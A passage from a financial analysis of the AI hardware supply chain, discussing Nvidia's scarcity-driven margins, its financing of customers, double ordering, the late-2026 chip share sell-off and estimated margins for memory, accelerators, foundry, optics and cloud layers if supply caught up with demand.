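Nvidia's gross margin has stayed between 72% and 75% in the quarters examined since October 2024, except the quarter of the H20 write-down. That is a better record than any memory maker's, and Nvidia achieved it while launching two new product generations, losing most of its sales in China and starting to pay much more for memory.

In all those quarters, however, customers wanted more accelerators than Nvidia could supply. A better baseline is the 62% to 65% gross margin that Nvidia earned in fiscal 2020 to 2022, before the AI boom. At today's unit costs, Nvidia would earn a 64% margin if it charged about 30% less.

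Not all of that 30% is scarcity rent. Data-centre systems were more profitable than gaming cards even before the boom, and they now make up almost all of Nvidia's sales. Its networking and software have also improved.

AMD's position is further evidence that Nvidia has an advantage. With a gross margin of about 50%, AMD can charge roughly half as much as Nvidia for a chip that costs the same to make. AMD still sells far less than Nvidia, though it is also short of wafers and packaging.

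As Nvidia's customers grow, its position weakens because they can spread the cost of designing their own chips over more units. In the earlier example, a custom chip cost $3 billion to design and saved $20,000 per accelerator. Amazon's latest order from Nvidia is for 2 million GPUs, and over that many chips the design would cost $1,500 each. For a company of Amazon's size, whether to use its own chip now depends almost entirely on how well the chip performs and how many it can get.

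Baker doubted that the custom chips were good enough. He considered Amazon's Trainium the strongest of the alternatives that imitate a GPU. He said Google's TPU had lost its lead in cost per token, partly because Google made cautious design choices for the eighth generation. He also thought Nvidia would copy any new type of chip that won a few per cent of the market. His firm also backed Cerebras, a rival chip designer, so he has interests on more than one side.

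A custom chip can lower Nvidia's margin if it is good enough for a hyperscaler to threaten to use it, even if Nvidia's chips are better. The threat is weak while the hyperscaler needs every chip it can get from any supplier. If supply caught up with demand, customers could use this threat in every negotiation.

### Customers that Nvidia helps to pay

Nvidia's investments in AI developers and guarantees for them make demand look stronger than it would be without this support. Customers' plans would allow Nvidia's revenue to double next fiscal year to about $850 billion, but the company has components for only about $740 billion, which leaves about $110 billion of demand unmet. Nvidia expects developers that rely on its financial support to account for about a quarter of its business, or roughly $185 billion.

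If all those developers stopped buying, the shortage of accelerators would disappear. This is an extreme case, because some of them could find other investors, and other companies might buy more GPUs to serve their users. But losing about 60% of these sales would end the shortage, and Nvidia would still have to honour its purchase commitments to suppliers.

Telephone equipment makers similarly financed their customers in the 1990s. By 2000, Lucent, then the largest in the United States, had committed about $8 billion to this financing, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. Many of the customers failed when investors stopped funding them, and Lucent lost both the loans and the orders.

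Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the OpenAI campus is also about a quarter of this year's expected revenue, and Nvidia has invested nearly another $50 billion. Unlike Lucent, it could absorb the loss, since the whole $155 billion is less than seven months of operating profit at this year's expected rate. The larger danger is that Nvidia would lose the orders at the same time.

中财网's *AI芯片抛售潮加剧 半导体板块重挫超5%* (2026) linked a July sell-off in chip shares to doubts about the return on AI infrastructure, after reports that Nvidia was helping to finance OpenAI's data centres. Nvidia has good reasons for some of this financing, since a promising developer may be unable to borrow. But the support means Nvidia's sales are not fully independent evidence of what AI computing is worth to its users.

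### Whether TSMC's caution prevents a bubble

Baker expects every important new technology to cause a bubble, in which investors fund too much capacity, supply gets ahead of demand and prices collapse. He thinks TSMC may prevent this by expanding slowly. He said that if TSMC expanded as fast as Nvidia wanted, Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of GPUs in 2026 or 2027, and at some point customers would have bought too many.

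He drew two contrasts with the telecom boom that ended in 2000. About 99% of optical fibre was unused then, while every GPU is busy now. Companies are also paying for most data centres from operating cash flow instead of borrowing.

The second contrast has weakened since he spoke. Amazon's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42 billion in the year to September, and CoreWeave's debt grew by a third in one quarter. Full use of GPUs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the companies renting them pay with investors' money. An AI developer that ran short of funding would stop renting, even if it had been using its GPUs fully.

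Baker acknowledges the main threat to his argument, since he expects Intel or Samsung to abandon restraint on expansion at some point and force the others to follow. Moadel, in *NVIDIA Could 10X Sales If It Weren’t for This One Bottleneck*, puts TSMC's share of the foundry market for advanced chips at 72%, so the outcome depends heavily on TSMC's plans. TSMC has already expanded those plans, with four more 3-nanometre factories due by 2028.

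The opposite argument is that a shortage causes overbuilding because it makes customers order more than they need. Suppose three customers each need 100 chips, but the supplier can make only 210 and so fills 70% of each order. Each customer then orders 143, expecting to get 100, and the supplier receives orders for 429 chips when the real need is 300. Each customer still gets only 70 and orders even more next time. When new factories open, the customers cancel the extra orders and use up their stock.

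*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes this behaviour in a study of how orders become more volatile at each step away from the final buyer. The same behaviour hurt the network equipment maker Cisco in 2001, when customers' orders disappeared and the company wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much double ordering there is in late 2026. SK hynix says demand is twice its supply, but a supplier would see that with or without double ordering. Nvidia's supply commitments, which Moadel put at $95.2 billion early in the year, nearly tripled by the end of July, growing far faster than its sales. Nvidia needs parts for its planned growth, but its suppliers also count those commitments when they decide how much to build.

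Deposits and take-or-pay clauses make it expensive for customers to order more than they need, so double ordering should be rarer under contracts with these terms. Most of Micron's sales and almost half of SK hynix's capacity fall outside such contracts.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different parts of the server. TSMC's caution limits how many accelerators the industry can build, and so how much HBM it can use. If memory makers expand to meet inflated orders while wafers and packaging remain scarce, memory could be in surplus while GPUs stay sold out. Memory prices would then fall, and Nvidia or TSMC could collect some of the money that now goes to memory makers.

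### What the fall in chip shares says about investors' doubts

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 15% in October 2026 and 12% in November. According to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026), these were its first consecutive monthly falls of more than 10% since 2008. At the end of November, the index was 35.5% below its June record but still up 33% for the year.

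Share prices also indicate how long investors expect the profits to last. In late October SK hynix traded at 3.1 times its forecast profit for 2027. If investors require 10% a year and receive all of the profit, that price makes sense if SK hynix earns the forecast amount for one year and about a quarter of it every year after that. If it earned the forecast amount for three years, the price would imply only about 8% of it each year after that. Investors therefore either expected profits to collapse or doubted the 2027 forecast.

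These prices also fell for reasons that have little to do with the supply of accelerators. Intel's shares were down 28% at one point on 30 October and led the index lower, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). Nvidia fell 25% in November, while Broadcom fell less than 1%. Nvidia's directors opened an investigation on 8 November into Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of another company. Nvidia later missed the deadline for its quarterly report after finding weaknesses in its financial controls, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026).

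Forced selling can also exaggerate a fall. After the index lost about a fifth of its value in July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet its lenders' demands, according to 智通财经's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！* (2026). Micron, SK hynix and Nvidia all later reported record quarters.

The index fell another 6.4% on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). OpenAI is among the largest users of the computing that these suppliers are building for, so its revenue is more relevant to demand than share prices are, though two months of flat revenue at one developer don't show that demand has peaked.

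### What each layer might earn if supply caught up

Micron's latest quarter, multiplied by four, gives revenue of $217 billion, cost of goods sold of $28 billion and operating expenses of about $10 billion. To earn a 10% return on its $81 billion of capital, Micron needs an operating profit of about $9.5 billion. At the same volume and costs, revenue of $48 billion would be enough, so prices could fall by 78%, which would leave a gross margin of 41%.

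A fall of that size would only return the common DDR4 chip to about $6, its price in September 2025, when Micron's margin was 46%.

Price floors would help Micron's gross margin. If they covered 35% of its volume at about 40% of today's prices, close to Krish Sankar's estimate after the summer's increases, and customers honoured them, the margin would be about 54%.

If Nvidia lost its own scarcity rent, cheaper memory would offset part of the loss. If memory is 29% of Nvidia's costs and its price falls by the same 78%, a system that now sells for 100 would cost about 19.5 to make instead of 25.2. If the system's price also fell by 40%, Nvidia's gross margin would still be about 67%, but its gross profit per system would be 46% lower.

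The same price cut would hurt cloud providers that already own systems. If new systems cost 40% less, a provider that bought one could rent out a GB300 for $2.61 an hour and earn the 34% margin in the earlier example. A provider that had paid $70,000 for the same machine would have to match that rent and earn only 11%, unless a long contract protected it.

The table applies a separate assumption to each layer, with volume unchanged except at TSMC.

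| Layer | Gross margin now | Assumption | Gross margin after | Fall in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Micron) | 87% | Price falls to a 10% return; floors hold or fail | 41–54% | 82–90% |
| Accelerators (Nvidia) | 75% | Price falls 30–50%; memory costs fall 78% | 61–72% | 32–59% |
| Foundry (TSMC) | 66% | Volume falls 15%; price falls 0–10%; two-thirds of costs are fixed | 58–62% | 20–33% |
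| Optical modules (Innolight) | 43% in late 2025 | Price falls 15% | 33% | 35% |
| Cloud (one GB300, no long contract) | 34% | New systems cost 40% less | 11% | 75% |

The price cuts for Nvidia, TSMC and Innolight are guesses. The middle of Nvidia's range is close to its margin before the boom. TSMC's estimated margin is somewhat above the 54% it earned in 2023, and its American factories could lower it by a few more points. The estimate for Innolight is the least reliable because it starts from a year-old margin.

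These estimates assume a balanced market, and the memory market rarely stays balanced for long. If memory makers overbuilt as they did before 2023, prices would fall below the level that earns a normal return. At half the balanced price, Micron would lose money on every chip it sold outside its contracts.
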